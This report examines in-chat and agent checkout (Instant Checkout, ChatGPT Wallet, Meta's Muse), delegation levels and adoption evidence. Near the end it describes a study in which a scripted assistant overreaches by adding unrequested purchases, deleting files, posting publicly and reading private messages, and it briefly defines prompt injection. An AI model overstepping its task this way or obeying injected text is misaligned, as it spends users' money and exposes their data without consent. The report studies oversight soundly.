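# What Consumer Checkout Shows About Letting AI Agents Act

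## What an in-chat purchase is and what it could test

An in-chat purchase is an order that a person places through an AI assistant instead of on the seller's own website. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opened the practice to a mass audience on 29 September 2025 with Instant Checkout, a feature that let people in the United States buy single items from Etsy sellers without leaving the conversation (*Buy it in ChatGPT*, 2025). In November 2026, the company began rolling out a wallet that lets its personal agents, known as dots, pay on retailers' websites, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). The industry calls all these purchases agentic commerce.

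An agent here is an AI system that takes actions through software tools or websites, as well as answering in text. In-chat checkout means completing a purchase through a chat assistant or personal agent, which passes the order and payment to the seller. This matters outside retail because the assistant is spending somebody's money. If enough people allow it, their orders could be one of the first mass tests of AI systems taking actions with financial consequences, and could inform decisions about what else to let agents do. The value of that test depends largely on how much the agent actually decides, and the easiest way to find out is to follow one order.

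### One order, from request to delivery

OpenAI's sample request at the launch was "best running shoes under $100". The user has decided she wants shoes and set a price cap, but she has said nothing about size, colour, brand or returns.

ChatGPT responds with a list of products chosen by OpenAI's ranking. According to *Key concepts*, OpenAI's guide for merchants, sellers supply the data for this list in a regularly refreshed file of prices, stock and descriptions. OpenAI says that it ranks products purely on relevance and that the small fee it collects from sellers has no influence. When several merchants sell the same shoe, however, it also weighs availability, price, quality, whether the merchant is the primary seller, and whether the merchant supports Instant Checkout. The user then picks a pair.

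ChatGPT and the seller's system then put the order together. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, ChatGPT opens a "checkout session" by sending the seller the item and the quantity. The seller's system returns a full cart with tax, delivery options, a total and any errors, such as an item that has sold out. The user can't pay until there is a delivery address. In OpenAI's worked example, the default is the cheapest delivery option, standard at 100, which brings the total to 430 with an item at 300 and tax of 30. Express delivery at 500 raises the total to 830. The choice of delivery, which few people would mention when asking for shoes, can therefore nearly double the bill. In this design, the seller's system proposes the default and the user can change it.

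The user then sees the order, the shipping details and the payment method, and confirms. This is per-purchase approval, in which the agent must get the user's consent to each order before paying.

Once she has agreed, ChatGPT asks the seller's payment provider for a payment token, a substitute card credential that hides her real card number. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* limits the token to a single use with one seller, in one checkout session, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry time. ChatGPT passes the token to the seller, whose payment provider submits the charge. The card issuer, the bank or card company that gave her the card, then approves or refuses the payment.

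The seller can also decline the order after running its own fraud checks. If it accepts, it ships the shoes and sends ChatGPT order updates. It remains responsible for refunds and for chargebacks, in which the card issuer reverses a payment after a dispute. Search Engine Journal describes a four-party model of buyer, agent, merchant and payment provider. That model fits the protocol fairly well, but it leaves out the card issuer, which can stop the purchase even when the other four approve it.

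Instant Checkout is the best-documented version of in-chat checkout, but it is no longer the only one. According to *OpenAI's agentic commerce shift*, a post from the payments company Checkout.com, OpenAI has since moved towards letting merchants keep control of the checkout. ChatGPT Wallet fits this model, as a dot shops on the retailer's own site. Before it pays, the user sees the merchant, items, total and card, then approves with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The card network issues a token, which the dot uses in the retailer's existing checkout.

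This way, the agent can do more of the choosing out of the user's sight. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) says that bots may roam freely and gather things to buy, but the human has to finalise everything. More can also go wrong after the user approves a purchase. Fraud software may flag a legitimate order, and some companies, including Amazon and Delta, ban purchases by agents. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports OpenAI's warning that an approved payment does not necessarily mean the order was placed, and that customers should look for the retailer's confirmation.

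### Five levels of delegation

An agent's action authority is what it may do on a person's behalf, and up to what limit, without asking again. Engineers have long graded this kind of authority. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of underwater machines, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. There are several competing schemes for grading AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of these schemes, sorts them by whether they grade the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role.

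The table classifies purchases by the user's role, because the practical question in spending is what a person still has to do before money moves.

| Level | What the agent does | What the person still does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recommend | Lists suitable products | Chooses, orders and pays | ChatGPT's ordinary product results |
| 2. Fill a cart | Picks items and puts them in a basket | Checks the basket and pays | Plugins that let agents manage a retailer's cart |
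| 3. Buy after approval | Prepares the order and pays once the person agrees | Approves each order | Instant Checkout, ChatGPT Wallet |
| 4. Buy within limits | Pays without asking, inside set bounds | Sets the bounds beforehand | Spending rules that OpenAI plans for ChatGPT Wallet |
| 5. Buy at the agent's discretion | Decides whether to buy, what and when | Finds out afterwards | A dress that arrives before a holiday, unrequested |

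The large step is from level 3 to level 4, where standing permission replaces approval of each purchase. The person consents in advance to a class of purchases, limited for example by amount, category or period. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* lists these three limits among the controls that OpenAI expects to offer eventually. People will set different limits. One shopper might let an agent reorder only dog food, while another might let it buy anything under $50. A person's auto-purchase line is the point up to which they would let an agent buy without asking. An agent commits overreach when it goes beyond what the user asked for or would have allowed. The user has a chance to spot overreach on the approval screen at level 3, but at level 4 she may learn of it from her card statement.

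*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and argues that this is a choice separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent that must ask before every action has low autonomy. Levels 3 and 4 in the table both fall under the paper's "approver" role, in which the user can specify beforehand which actions need approval. They differ only in whether payment is one of those actions.

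They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to carry out intended actions and depends on the tools available to the agent. ChatGPT Wallet illustrates the distinction because it gives the dot a new tool, the means to pay on many websites, without changing its autonomy over payment.

The payments company Stripe uses a different five-level scale, which is easy to confuse with the one in the table. In *Agentic commerce under the hood*, a talk by Stripe's product staff, the levels mostly track how little the shopper has to specify. At level 1 she tells the agent exactly what to buy; at level 2 she describes what she needs; at level 3 the agent remembers her preferences; at level 4 she gives it a budget; and at level 5 a holiday dress arrives without her asking. A shopper who describes her needs loosely but insists on approving the order would be at level 2 on Stripe's scale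 and level 3 in the table. The speakers placed most consumer uses at Stripe's levels 1 and 2. Stripe's founders said much the same in their annual letter, according to Payments Dive, and added that some people had overhyped the field too early.

### The argument and the evidence it needs

The case for treating checkout as a test of AI agents depends on five premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true: many people take part, the money is real, the agent holds some authority, observers can see the errors, and the setting resembles others in which people might grant agents authority.

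Measuring participation requires a count of people who have completed purchases through an agent, preferably with the number who bought that way again. Figures for access and surveys of intention are poor substitutes because they don't count purchases. An example of the first is that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users when Instant Checkout opened. An example of the second is the Boston Consulting Group finding, cited by Payments Dive, that about 81% of consumers are inclined to use such tools.

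An in-chat purchase charges a real card, but we still need evidence of how much money is at stake and who loses it when an order goes wrong. Kyle Dorcas of the furniture maker Ashley, speaking on a panel in the Stripe talk, said that the company had not "sold a ton" through AI channels and that hardly anyone would buy a $6,000 sectional sofa that way yet. Customers did buy the cheaper items. Wallet users also keep their card's protections for eligible disputes, so a shopper may risk less than the purchase price. If most orders are small and refundable, they provide little evidence of how people behave when a mistake would mean a serious loss.

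The premise about authority is the most doubtful. The Stack's *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT* called the label "agentic commerce" premature on launch day, because a human was still finding the product and clicking the button. That is more accurate than Search Engine Journal's history of online shopping, which heads its 2025 entry with the disappearance of the buyer, even though its own account of Instant Checkout has the buyer confirming the order. Stripe also has people approve each payment that an agent makes with its Link wallet, and Visa expects most transactions to involve human approval at first, according to Fortune (2026).

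The agent still has some authority. A user who asks for running shoes and sees only a handful has let the software discard the rest. Feng and colleagues also raise the problem of rubber-stamping, in which users lose interest and approve without looking. An agent whose user taps "yes" to everything has, in effect, more authority than its designers gave it. To establish the premise, researchers would therefore need either a good number of purchases at level 4 or above, or a measurement of how carefully people read what they approve at level 3.

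To observe errors, someone has to compare what the user asked for, what the user approved and what arrived. OpenAI has the conversation, the seller has the order and the issuer has any dispute. ChatGPT Wallet helps by keeping a record of each approval. Measuring an error rate also requires a count of all purchases and a way to catch mistakes that nobody complained about, such as a worse product at a higher price. Fraud figures do not measure these errors, because an agent that buys the wrong size by mistake commits no fraud. The Stripe speakers said that they had seen no material rise in fraud through agent channels, but they gave part of the credit to the humans still in the loop, so the finding may not hold once humans are no longer involved.

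Generalising from purchases to other settings assumes that they are alike, which has to be checked feature by feature. A purchase has a stated price, a seller who can refuse and, often, a way to get the money back. It also has a clear moment of commitment. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem how an agent can reliably know which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. In a shop, the action that charges the card is a fairly obvious answer, but an agent that edits files or sends emails has no such marker.

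The premises are also in tension. Having people approve every order probably makes them more willing to take part and should limit their losses, but it does so by withholding from the agent the authority that the test is supposed to be about.

### In what sense it is a first

Software was moving money without a person approving each transaction long before ChatGPT. Banks pay household bills on standing instructions, and trading firms run programs that buy and sell securities far faster than a person could approve each trade. In-chat checkout came later and is smaller in both money and volume.

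Voice ordering is a closer precedent. Amazon launched its Echo speaker in November 2014 with the promise of shopping without a screen, which Search Engine Journal judges mostly unfulfilled. Fortune noted that the speaker's assistant, Alexa, could shop only on Amazon. Companies that build on language models had also released purchase features before Instant Checkout. The search company Perplexity launched "Buy with Pro" in November 2024, and in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could fill in forms and complete purchases on websites. In-chat checkout is still among the first chances for the general public to have a language model interpret a loosely worded request and carry it through to payment at many unrelated sellers.

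An in-chat purchase differs from the older systems because the model has to interpret the request. A standing order names a payee, an amount and a date, so if the bank pays the wrong sum, anyone can look up the instruction and see the mistake. A conventional trading program follows rules that its developers wrote down. "Gifts for a ceramics lover", another of OpenAI's sample requests, contains no such rule, so the model has to supply the missing terms. If it picks a glazing kit for someone who collects ceramics but doesn't make them, reasonable people could disagree about whether it made an error.

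A language model also reads text from strangers as it works, such as product descriptions and web pages. This text comes from sellers and occasionally from thieves. Prompt injection is text placed in a page or message so that an agent will treat it as an instruction. A standing order does not have this weakness, because the electricity company cannot increase the payment by writing an instruction on the bill.

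## How many people have let an AI system spend their money

Every ChatGPT user in the United States could use Instant Checkout, but later statements from Etsy and Walmart suggest that few did. A year later Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released a personal agent called Muse, which seems to have attracted many more buyers in six weeks. If there has been a mass test of people letting an AI system spend their money, it probably began with Muse in September 2026, though Meta's figures leave its size quite uncertain.

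### Instant Checkout, September 2025 to March 2026

Shoppers faced few obstacles to using Instant Checkout. Both free users and subscribers could buy through ChatGPT, although the 700 million weekly users cited in the launch announcement can't all have been eligible, because the feature was limited to the United States, which has about half that many people. OpenAI promised that over a million merchants on Shopify, which makes software for online shops, were "coming soon", and that carts for several items would follow. Etsy alone had millions of items on sale through the feature, from vases to keychains, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026).

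In mid-February 2026 the trade press still described OpenAI as expanding in agentic commerce, as in Digital Commerce 360's *OpenAI expands agentic commerce push* (2026). About three weeks later The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was scaling the feature back. Shoppers would pay in retailers' own apps inside ChatGPT or on the retailers' websites. OpenAI confirmed the change on 24 March in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), just under six months after the launch.

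Reports differ on how many Shopify merchants ever went live. The Information put the number at a dozen. Roughly a month earlier, Shopify had told the research firm Forrester that the number was about 30 and climbing. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* includes both figures. The later figure is lower, even though Shopify had said the number was rising. Some shops may have dropped out, or the two sources may have meant different things by "live". Shopify also had an obvious interest in the larger figure.

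The difference hardly matters here, because even 30 is only 0.003% of a million. But neither figure covers all the sellers. The Keyword, a news site, later wrote that only around 12 merchants had ever gone live, which can't be right because Etsy's sellers and Walmart were also using the feature.

### Why so few people bought

OpenAI wrote that the first version of Instant Checkout lacked the flexibility it wanted to offer merchants, so it would let them use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products. The post gives no figure for purchases.

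The retailers have been more candid. An Etsy spokesperson told Modern Retail that the feature had not produced a large volume of sales, though ChatGPT's recommendations were sending Etsy useful traffic. Daniel Danker, who runs Walmart's AI work, called sales through the feature disappointing. The conversion rate (the share of shoppers who go on to buy) was about a third as high for products sold inside the chat as for products that required clicking out to Walmart's site. This is the closest available evidence to a controlled comparison, but Walmart appears to have compared two different sets of products, which may explain part of the gap. The Information's source said OpenAI's staff had noticed that people researched products in ChatGPT but didn't buy them there.

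Convenience explains the details better than a reluctance to let an AI system handle money. Danker said that customers wanted everything in one box and feared receiving five if every item checked out separately. Many already had other things in their Walmart cart. The Keyword adds that shoppers preferred familiar sites that already held their payment details and account history. A shopper who followed a link to Walmart lost very little convenience and could use her existing cart and saved card.

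Retailers had their own reasons to hold back. Marshal Cohen, chief retail adviser at the research firm Circana, told Modern Retail that retailers want the chance to show customers their other products and have no reason to give someone else control of their customers. An executive at a large specialty retailer said in October 2025 that Instant Checkout would need live stock data, coupons, loyalty schemes and store pick-up before it was ready. According to Forrester, poor stock data led assistants to show people items that had sold out and exclusive products that the retailer had never meant to sell that way.

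The Keyword also reports that OpenAI had not built the systems to collect sales tax across the US states. This is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's design, in which the merchant is the legal seller and calculates the tax in its own system. The claim may stem from laws in some states that require a marketplace, instead of its sellers, to collect the tax.

A shortage of shops can't be the whole explanation, because Etsy had millions of items available and still sold little. But the likely buyers were people who already searched for products in ChatGPT, a smaller group than its total audience. In Forrester's December 2025 survey of US online adults, 35% of Generation Z, 32% of millennials and 23% of Generation X had used ChatGPT to search for products in the past month, while the share among older people was in single digits.

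In March 2026, Forrester also asked regular users of such assistants what they used them for, and completing a purchase came last. This may partly reflect a lack of access, since the respondents included people in Britain and Canada, who had never had access to Instant Checkout.

The low sales are therefore poor evidence about trust. Shoppers approved every order, so they risked little by using the feature, and they also gained little from it.

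### What Meta has counted

Meta's Muse agent became available in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. It can browse the web, send emails and book travel on a person's behalf, and Meta had arranged with Stripe for it to make purchases from the start. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on an earnings call on 21 October that more than 10 million people had set up a Muse agent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

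An outside figure is compatible with that number. Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, put Muse's downloads at 10.9 million, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta's Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*. This is only a partial check, because a download isn't a working agent. Ten million people is a lot for six weeks, but it is still under 3% of the population of the two countries.

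The share who shopped is much less clear, because accounts of the call disagree. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* reports that over 25% of users use the agent "to shop", and separately that the average purchase is above $200. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that more than a quarter of users averaged purchases over $200, which would mean that more than a quarter bought something. Osmonbekov gives the quarter as the share who use the agent daily, and reports only that shopping was the most common activity. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* also ranks shopping first and gives a $200 average, but it gives no share of users.

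Marketing Brew's version seems the most likely to be correct. Asianet Newsable probably combined two statements, one about how many people shopped and one about the size of a purchase. Someone who asked Muse to compare vacuum cleaners and then bought nothing could still count as having shopped under Marketing Brew's wording.

Some of them certainly did buy, because there could be no average purchase otherwise. Zuckerberg said that Meta had to get Stripe to raise its credit limits in the first week because "the volumes were above what any of us expected". *Meta's Muse AI*, by Sunny K S, reports that he also gave two reasons to start charging earlier than Meta normally would with a new product, the amount of shopping already going on and the cost of computing. Meta plans to take a fee from businesses when Muse helps them complete a sale, which makes sense only if sales are happening.

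None of this gives the number of buyers. Zuckerberg didn't say how high the credit limits had been, and a low limit set by cautious people is easy to exceed. Stripe declined to comment to Osmonbekov. Meta was also addressing investors after spending almost $35 billion on capital projects that quarter, so it had a strong reason to pick its most flattering numbers. A large number of completed purchases would have been more impressive than a number of accounts, but press reports of the call don't include one.

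Rough estimates of how many people bought something through Muse vary widely. If a quarter of all 10 million account holders shopped and each bought something, Muse had about 2.5 million buyers, and one $200 purchase each would total $500 million. If the quarter applies only to daily users, who are about a quarter of account holders, the number of buyers falls to around 600,000, or fewer if many of those shoppers only browsed.

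The $200 figure is an average over purchases, and Muse books travel, so a modest number of flights and hotel rooms could pull it well above what a typical user spends. A wrong order of that size would annoy most people, though it would not be a serious loss for most Muse users.

Muse probably sells so much more than Instant Checkout partly because it doesn't depend on merchants joining a scheme, which is one of the main limits on Instant Checkout. It can use a shop's website roughly as a person would, unless the shop keeps it out, as Amazon has done. Muse's users also chose to set up an agent that does things for them, whereas most people open ChatGPT to ask a question.

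This advantage may not last. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects agents to start dealing with businesses' own agents instead of navigating websites like humans, under a standard Meta is developing with partners including Shopify and Walmart. Merchants' willingness to participate would then matter again, and Li conceded that adoption would probably be uneven. Some employers are restricting Muse's access over security concerns, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026).

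Early retention looks good, though six weeks is a short period to judge by. Marketing Brew cites a Sensor Tower estimate that 23% of Muse users were still active after 14 days, compared with an average of 16% for rivals including ChatGPT, Grok and Claude. But people can keep using Muse without buying through it again, and a second purchase would be better evidence that the first one went well.

### Where the products sit on the five levels

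ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, has a much narrower audience than Muse or Instant Checkout. It is open to adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and hold an eligible American card. These subscribers already pay a lot for AI, so their behaviour will be a poor guide to everyone else's.

The table places the main products on the five levels of delegation from the previous section.

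| Product | Audience | Level | Evidence on purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout | ChatGPT users in the US, September 2025 to March 2026 | 3: buys after approval | Low volume at Etsy, disappointing sales at Walmart |
| Retailers' apps inside ChatGPT | ChatGPT users, with different apps from different retailers | 1 or 2: the shopper pays the retailer | Instacart gets a very small share of its orders through AI agents |
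| Muse | Over 10 million accounts in the US and Canada, from September 2026 | 1 when it only finds products; 3 or higher when it buys | Average purchase over $200, number of buyers unknown |
| ChatGPT Wallet | ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US, from November 2026 | 3: buys after approval | None at launch |

When OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, it moved most of its shoppers down the scale. The Lowe's app in ChatGPT, for instance, is at level 1 because it shows products and their availability, then links to the Lowe's website for the purchase. Instacart's app is closer to level 2 because it helps with a grocery basket, but customers still pay on Instacart's site. Instacart told Modern Retail that this lets it account for substitutions, dietary preferences and live prices. ChatGPT, the best-known chat assistant, therefore had almost no authority over payment for about eight months.

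Muse is harder to place because the figures from the earnings call combine purchases that users approved one at a time with any that Muse made under a standing permission. If users individually approved nearly all of them, the purchases are a large test of level 3 but hardly test level 4.

The figures for ChatGPT and Muse are a partial count, limited to North America. Google has begun to offer its own checkout in Canada through its Gemini assistant and the AI Mode of its search engine, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). This checkout belongs at level 3 if the shopper confirms each order. Amazon, Microsoft and several Chinese companies also run shopping assistants.

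Market forecasts can't replace the missing counts. Digiday cites a forecast from the research company eMarketer that American sales through agents will grow by about 11% a year, from $1.44 billion in 2026 to $1.76 billion in 2028, and then reach $2.17 trillion in 2030. The last figure would mean a thousandfold increase in two years. "Trillion" is presumably a mistake for "billion", but the forecast shouldn't be relied on until it has been checked against eMarketer's own figures.

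### Does pressing "buy" delegate anything?

The Stack objected on launch day that a human still did the clicking in Instant Checkout, and that objection would stand even if the service had sold a great deal. Forrester makes the related point that "agentic" technically implies more autonomy than these services have. On this view, what counts in shopping is the authority to commit the money, and the user never gave that up. A million Instant Checkout orders would show that people had approved a million of their own purchases, much as they do with a card saved in a browser.

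The usual reply is that the agent still chose the products and assembled the order, and there is some evidence that this kind of influence affects spending. PYMNTS, a payments industry news and research company, found that 45% of consumers who shop with AI had bought from a retailer that was new to them. According to Adobe data reported in Digiday, people who reached American retail sites from AI tools in September 2026 bought at a rate 90% higher than other visitors, up from 9% lower in August 2025.

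Neither figure is conclusive. People who shop without AI also try new retailers, and the PYMNTS summary doesn't compare the two groups. The visitors in Adobe's data may have already decided to buy before they left the chat, and the AI tool may not have influenced that decision.

The reply would also apply to search engines, which have determined which shoes people see for more than two decades. Yet few would say that a person who buys the third result has let Google spend her money. Influence over a choice is a real power that regulators may well care about, but it isn't the same as permission to act. A person delegates only if the agent takes over part of the job she would otherwise have done, and she doesn't then redo that part herself.

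By that standard, the answer depends on the product. An Instant Checkout user saw a list, chose a product and confirmed the details. The agent had taken over only some of the searching and form-filling, so the objection is basically right. A personal agent that works on retailers' websites can take over much more. Suppose someone asks for a carry-on suitcase under $200 that a budget airline will accept. If the agent gives her a list of ten cases, she can compare the dimensions. If it returns one case, one seller and a total, she can refuse it, but she would have to repeat the search to find out whether a better one existed or whether the agent had checked the right airline's rules.

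She still decides whether to spend, but the agent mostly decides what to buy. Such purchases test an agent's judgement, and mistakes in them cost real money. Muse's sales may therefore be a better test than the same volume of Instant Checkout sales would have been, if Muse's users really do let it choose. But these purchases reveal very little about how an agent would behave, or how its owner would feel, if it could pay without asking.

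### What people say they would allow

Surveys can't establish how many people have bought through an agent, even with direct questions. Marketing Brew cites one from Feedvisor, a company that sells software to online retailers, in which more than 15% of consumers said they used ChatGPT to research products and 10% said they used it to make a purchase. If that held for all American adults, there would be more than 25 million buyers, and Etsy and Walmart would surely have noticed them. Instant Checkout had also been gone for about seven months by the time Marketing Brew cited the survey. Many respondents probably meant that they had bought something ChatGPT suggested, but from a shop in the ordinary way.

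People's answers about their willingness to use shopping agents vary widely with the wording of the question. The Boston Consulting Group's 81%, from the previous section, covers people inclined to use shopping agents at all. Okta, which sells login and identity software, asked consumers how likely they would be to let an AI agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first. Digiday reports that 31% said very or rather likely and 67% said unlikely, while 41% said they wouldn't do it at all. PYMNTS found that more than half of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 6% would let one buy something on its own.

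Digiday gives no sample size for Okta's survey, and the public summary from PYMNTS gives neither a sample size nor the exact question. The gap between 31% and 6% could therefore come partly from who answered. It could also come from the wording, since people would likely answer the two questions differently. "Without reviewing it first" suggests level 4, where the shopper has asked for something and skips the final check. "On its own" could easily mean level 5, where the agent decides that the shopper needs something.

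As reported, neither question mentions an amount or a type of product, so the answers don't show what people would let an agent buy automatically or how much they would let it spend. Someone who would let an agent reorder $20 of dog food, but nothing else, has no good way to answer. Walmart already lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, and the number who choose each cap would be more informative than another survey.

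In Okta's survey, 62% of early adopters of AI said they would let an agent complete a purchase unchecked, twice the overall share, and 42% said they would be very likely to. The first 10 million users of Meta's Muse presumably include many of these people, so later users could be more reluctant to let it buy things. The early adopters could also change their minds. Eric Schmitt, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Marketing Brew that it was too soon to tell how widely people would adopt shopping by agent, and that a little buyer's remorse could put them off.

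## What approving every purchase catches and misses

ChatGPT Wallet users cannot skip the approval screen, which shows the merchant, items, total and card, or the face or fingerprint check that follows. A dot can have more freedom in other work. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users give their dot a goal and define what it can do on its own. For payments, OpenAI requires every user to approve each purchase, at least until it adds the advance rules it is planning.

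Instant Checkout also required approval for every purchase, and OpenAI described its users as explicitly confirming each step. But an Instant Checkout buyer had just picked the product from a list, whereas a Wallet user may first see it on the approval screen. A dot keeps working between conversations, so the request could also arrive while she is cooking dinner. The descriptions of the screen in Hindustan Times, The Paypers and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026) don't mention a delivery date, return terms or the products the dot considered and rejected.

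Meta's Muse apparently works much like Wallet. Engadget compares Wallet's security check to Muse's. If the comparison is accurate, Muse's users approve each purchase, and its sales belong at level 3 on the scale of delegation. But this is a passing remark in a story about a rival product, so it makes level 3 more likely but doesn't confirm it.

### What an approval proves

An approval can be evidence that a particular person agreed to pay, that she saw certain details, and that she understood what she was buying. Wallet gives good evidence of who agreed, because the phone must match a face or fingerprint its owner has registered. A plain tap would be weaker evidence, since anyone holding the unlocked phone could make it. Wallet also gives fair evidence of what the user saw, because each approval leaves a record of what she authorised the dot to buy.

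That record could matter in a dispute. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that Visa will apply essentially the same rules to agents' purchases as to any others. It will ask whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. A record of the items and the total is some evidence that the consumer intended the purchase, but it could also count against a shopper who approved the order without reading it.

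Neither the face scan nor the record shows that the shopper understood the order. The shopper who wanted a carry-on suitcase for a budget airline, for example, could use the screen to catch a wrong quantity, a price over her budget or an obviously dubious seller, but not a suitcase that the airline would refuse. The screen mostly helps shoppers catch mistakes they can recognize without research.

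An item the shopper never asked for should be among the easiest mistakes to catch, because the screen plainly shows its name and price.

### An experiment with unrequested purchases

People often approve such items anyway. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant in August 2026. The assistant worked through a scripted day of 18 actions before and during a trip. Eleven of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the participant's assigned tasks.

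The other seven were overreach. The assistant tried to add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 airport lounge pass, call the airport to confirm the flight, permanently delete an old work timesheet, read recent bank transactions, post publicly that the user was travelling, and read private messages. It disguised none of these actions, and whenever it asked for permission, the participant saw a plain description with the amount, the recipient or the data involved.

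Yan compared three ways of giving permission. The first group allowed or denied each action themselves. For the second group, a language model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5) reviewed the actions first, let some run and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each rule, they chose whether the assistant could act automatically, had to ask first or could never act.

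| Design | People | Average requests for approval | Overreach blocked | Approved the $12 insurance | Approved the $25 lounge pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 12 of 34 (35%) | 11 of 34 (32%) |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 22 of 44 (50%) | 17 of 44 (39%) |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 19 of 31 asked (61%) | 19 of 31 asked (61%) |

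People asked to approve every action still let about 40% of the overreach through, and roughly a third of them accepted each unrequested purchase.

This isn't quite an error rate, because Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, and someone who accepts $12 travel insurance may simply want it. The call to the airport is the clearest example. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action, 30 allowed it, presumably because it seemed helpful and cost nothing. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

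People also seem to have approved things they hadn't wanted. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle several examples, including an optional add-on or pass that they hadn't requested. In 56 cases, a participant who wrote rules was asked to approve an action after saying "never" to the matching example. They approved it in 24. Some may have had good reasons to reconsider once they saw the details. At the end, Yan asked participants whether each completed action was fine or not what they had wanted. Those answers would help separate welcome extras from mistakes, but the paper doesn't report them.

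The 53.9% for model review reflects the participants' refusals, because the model could only allow an action or refer it to them. The model filtered well, referring all seven overreach actions and only three necessary ones, which cut the number of requests from 18 to 10. But it made only one decision for each of 18 scripted actions, which is a very small test. Yan doesn't test the difference of about six points between this group and the group asked to approve every action, and with groups this small it could easily be chance.

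Asking people about everything did little harm to the assistant's useful work. They let it complete 94.1% of the necessary actions, compared with 96.9% in the group with model review, and spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

### Why people who wrote rules approved more

After adjusting for differences between the actions, Yan found that people who set their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve every action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). They also blocked about 14 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

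Careless rules explain only a small part of this. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under a rule that allowed them, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. They had chosen "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 rules about money, so most of them had effectively gone back to approving each action. They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action and 46% in the group with model review. Their approval rate was the highest of the three groups for all seven actions.

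Part of the gap could be a selection effect. Ten of the 35 rule-writers had banned the assistant from reading private information, so they never received a request to read it, and the people who did receive one were probably more permissive to begin with. The effect is too small to explain the gap in purchases, because only four people chose anything other than "ask me first" for money. Even if all four had banned spending altogether, 19 of 35 people, or 54%, would still have bought each of the extras, well above the 35% and 32% among people who approved every action.

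Different attitudes before the experiment don't seem to explain it either. When Yan adjusted for participants' earlier answers, the gap in approval rates between the rule-writers and the group with model review fell only from 20.6 points to 19.5.

Yan says the data can't show why the rule-writers approved more, so the remaining explanations are guesses. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, so that a request seemed like a formality. But the rule-writers didn't report feeling reliably more in control than the other groups, which is weak evidence against this idea. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much overreach they let through.

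How Yan recruited the rule-writing group also weakens the comparison. The study first assigned people to the three designs at random, but later added participants only to this group, and they made up more than half of its final members. These late additions don't explain the result, because the rule-writers did even worse in the randomised sample alone, blocking 25 points less than people asked to approve each purchase. However, that sample contained only 16 rule-writers.

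A bigger limitation is that nobody had any money at stake. Participants received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes, and the bank account, the messages and the trip all belonged to a fictional user. This could bias the results in either direction. People may be careless with an imaginary $25, but they also knew that their job was to supervise the assistant, so they may have been more attentive than someone who gets a payment request on a crowded bus. The assistant also overreached in seven of its 18 actions. A commercial agent that overreached this often would soon lose its users, and people who rarely see mistakes probably check less carefully for them.

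### How other agents ask for permission

Outside shopping, agents from the same companies handle approval in quite different ways. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, none of them a checkout product. They found that the agents tended towards two extremes. Either the agent kept asking for approval, or a language model decided what needed approval and the user had little insight into its decisions.

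OpenAI offered both extremes within ChatGPT. The ordinary chat mode required explicit approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or approve anything in advance. The agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no permission settings and freely did things such as opening Gmail.

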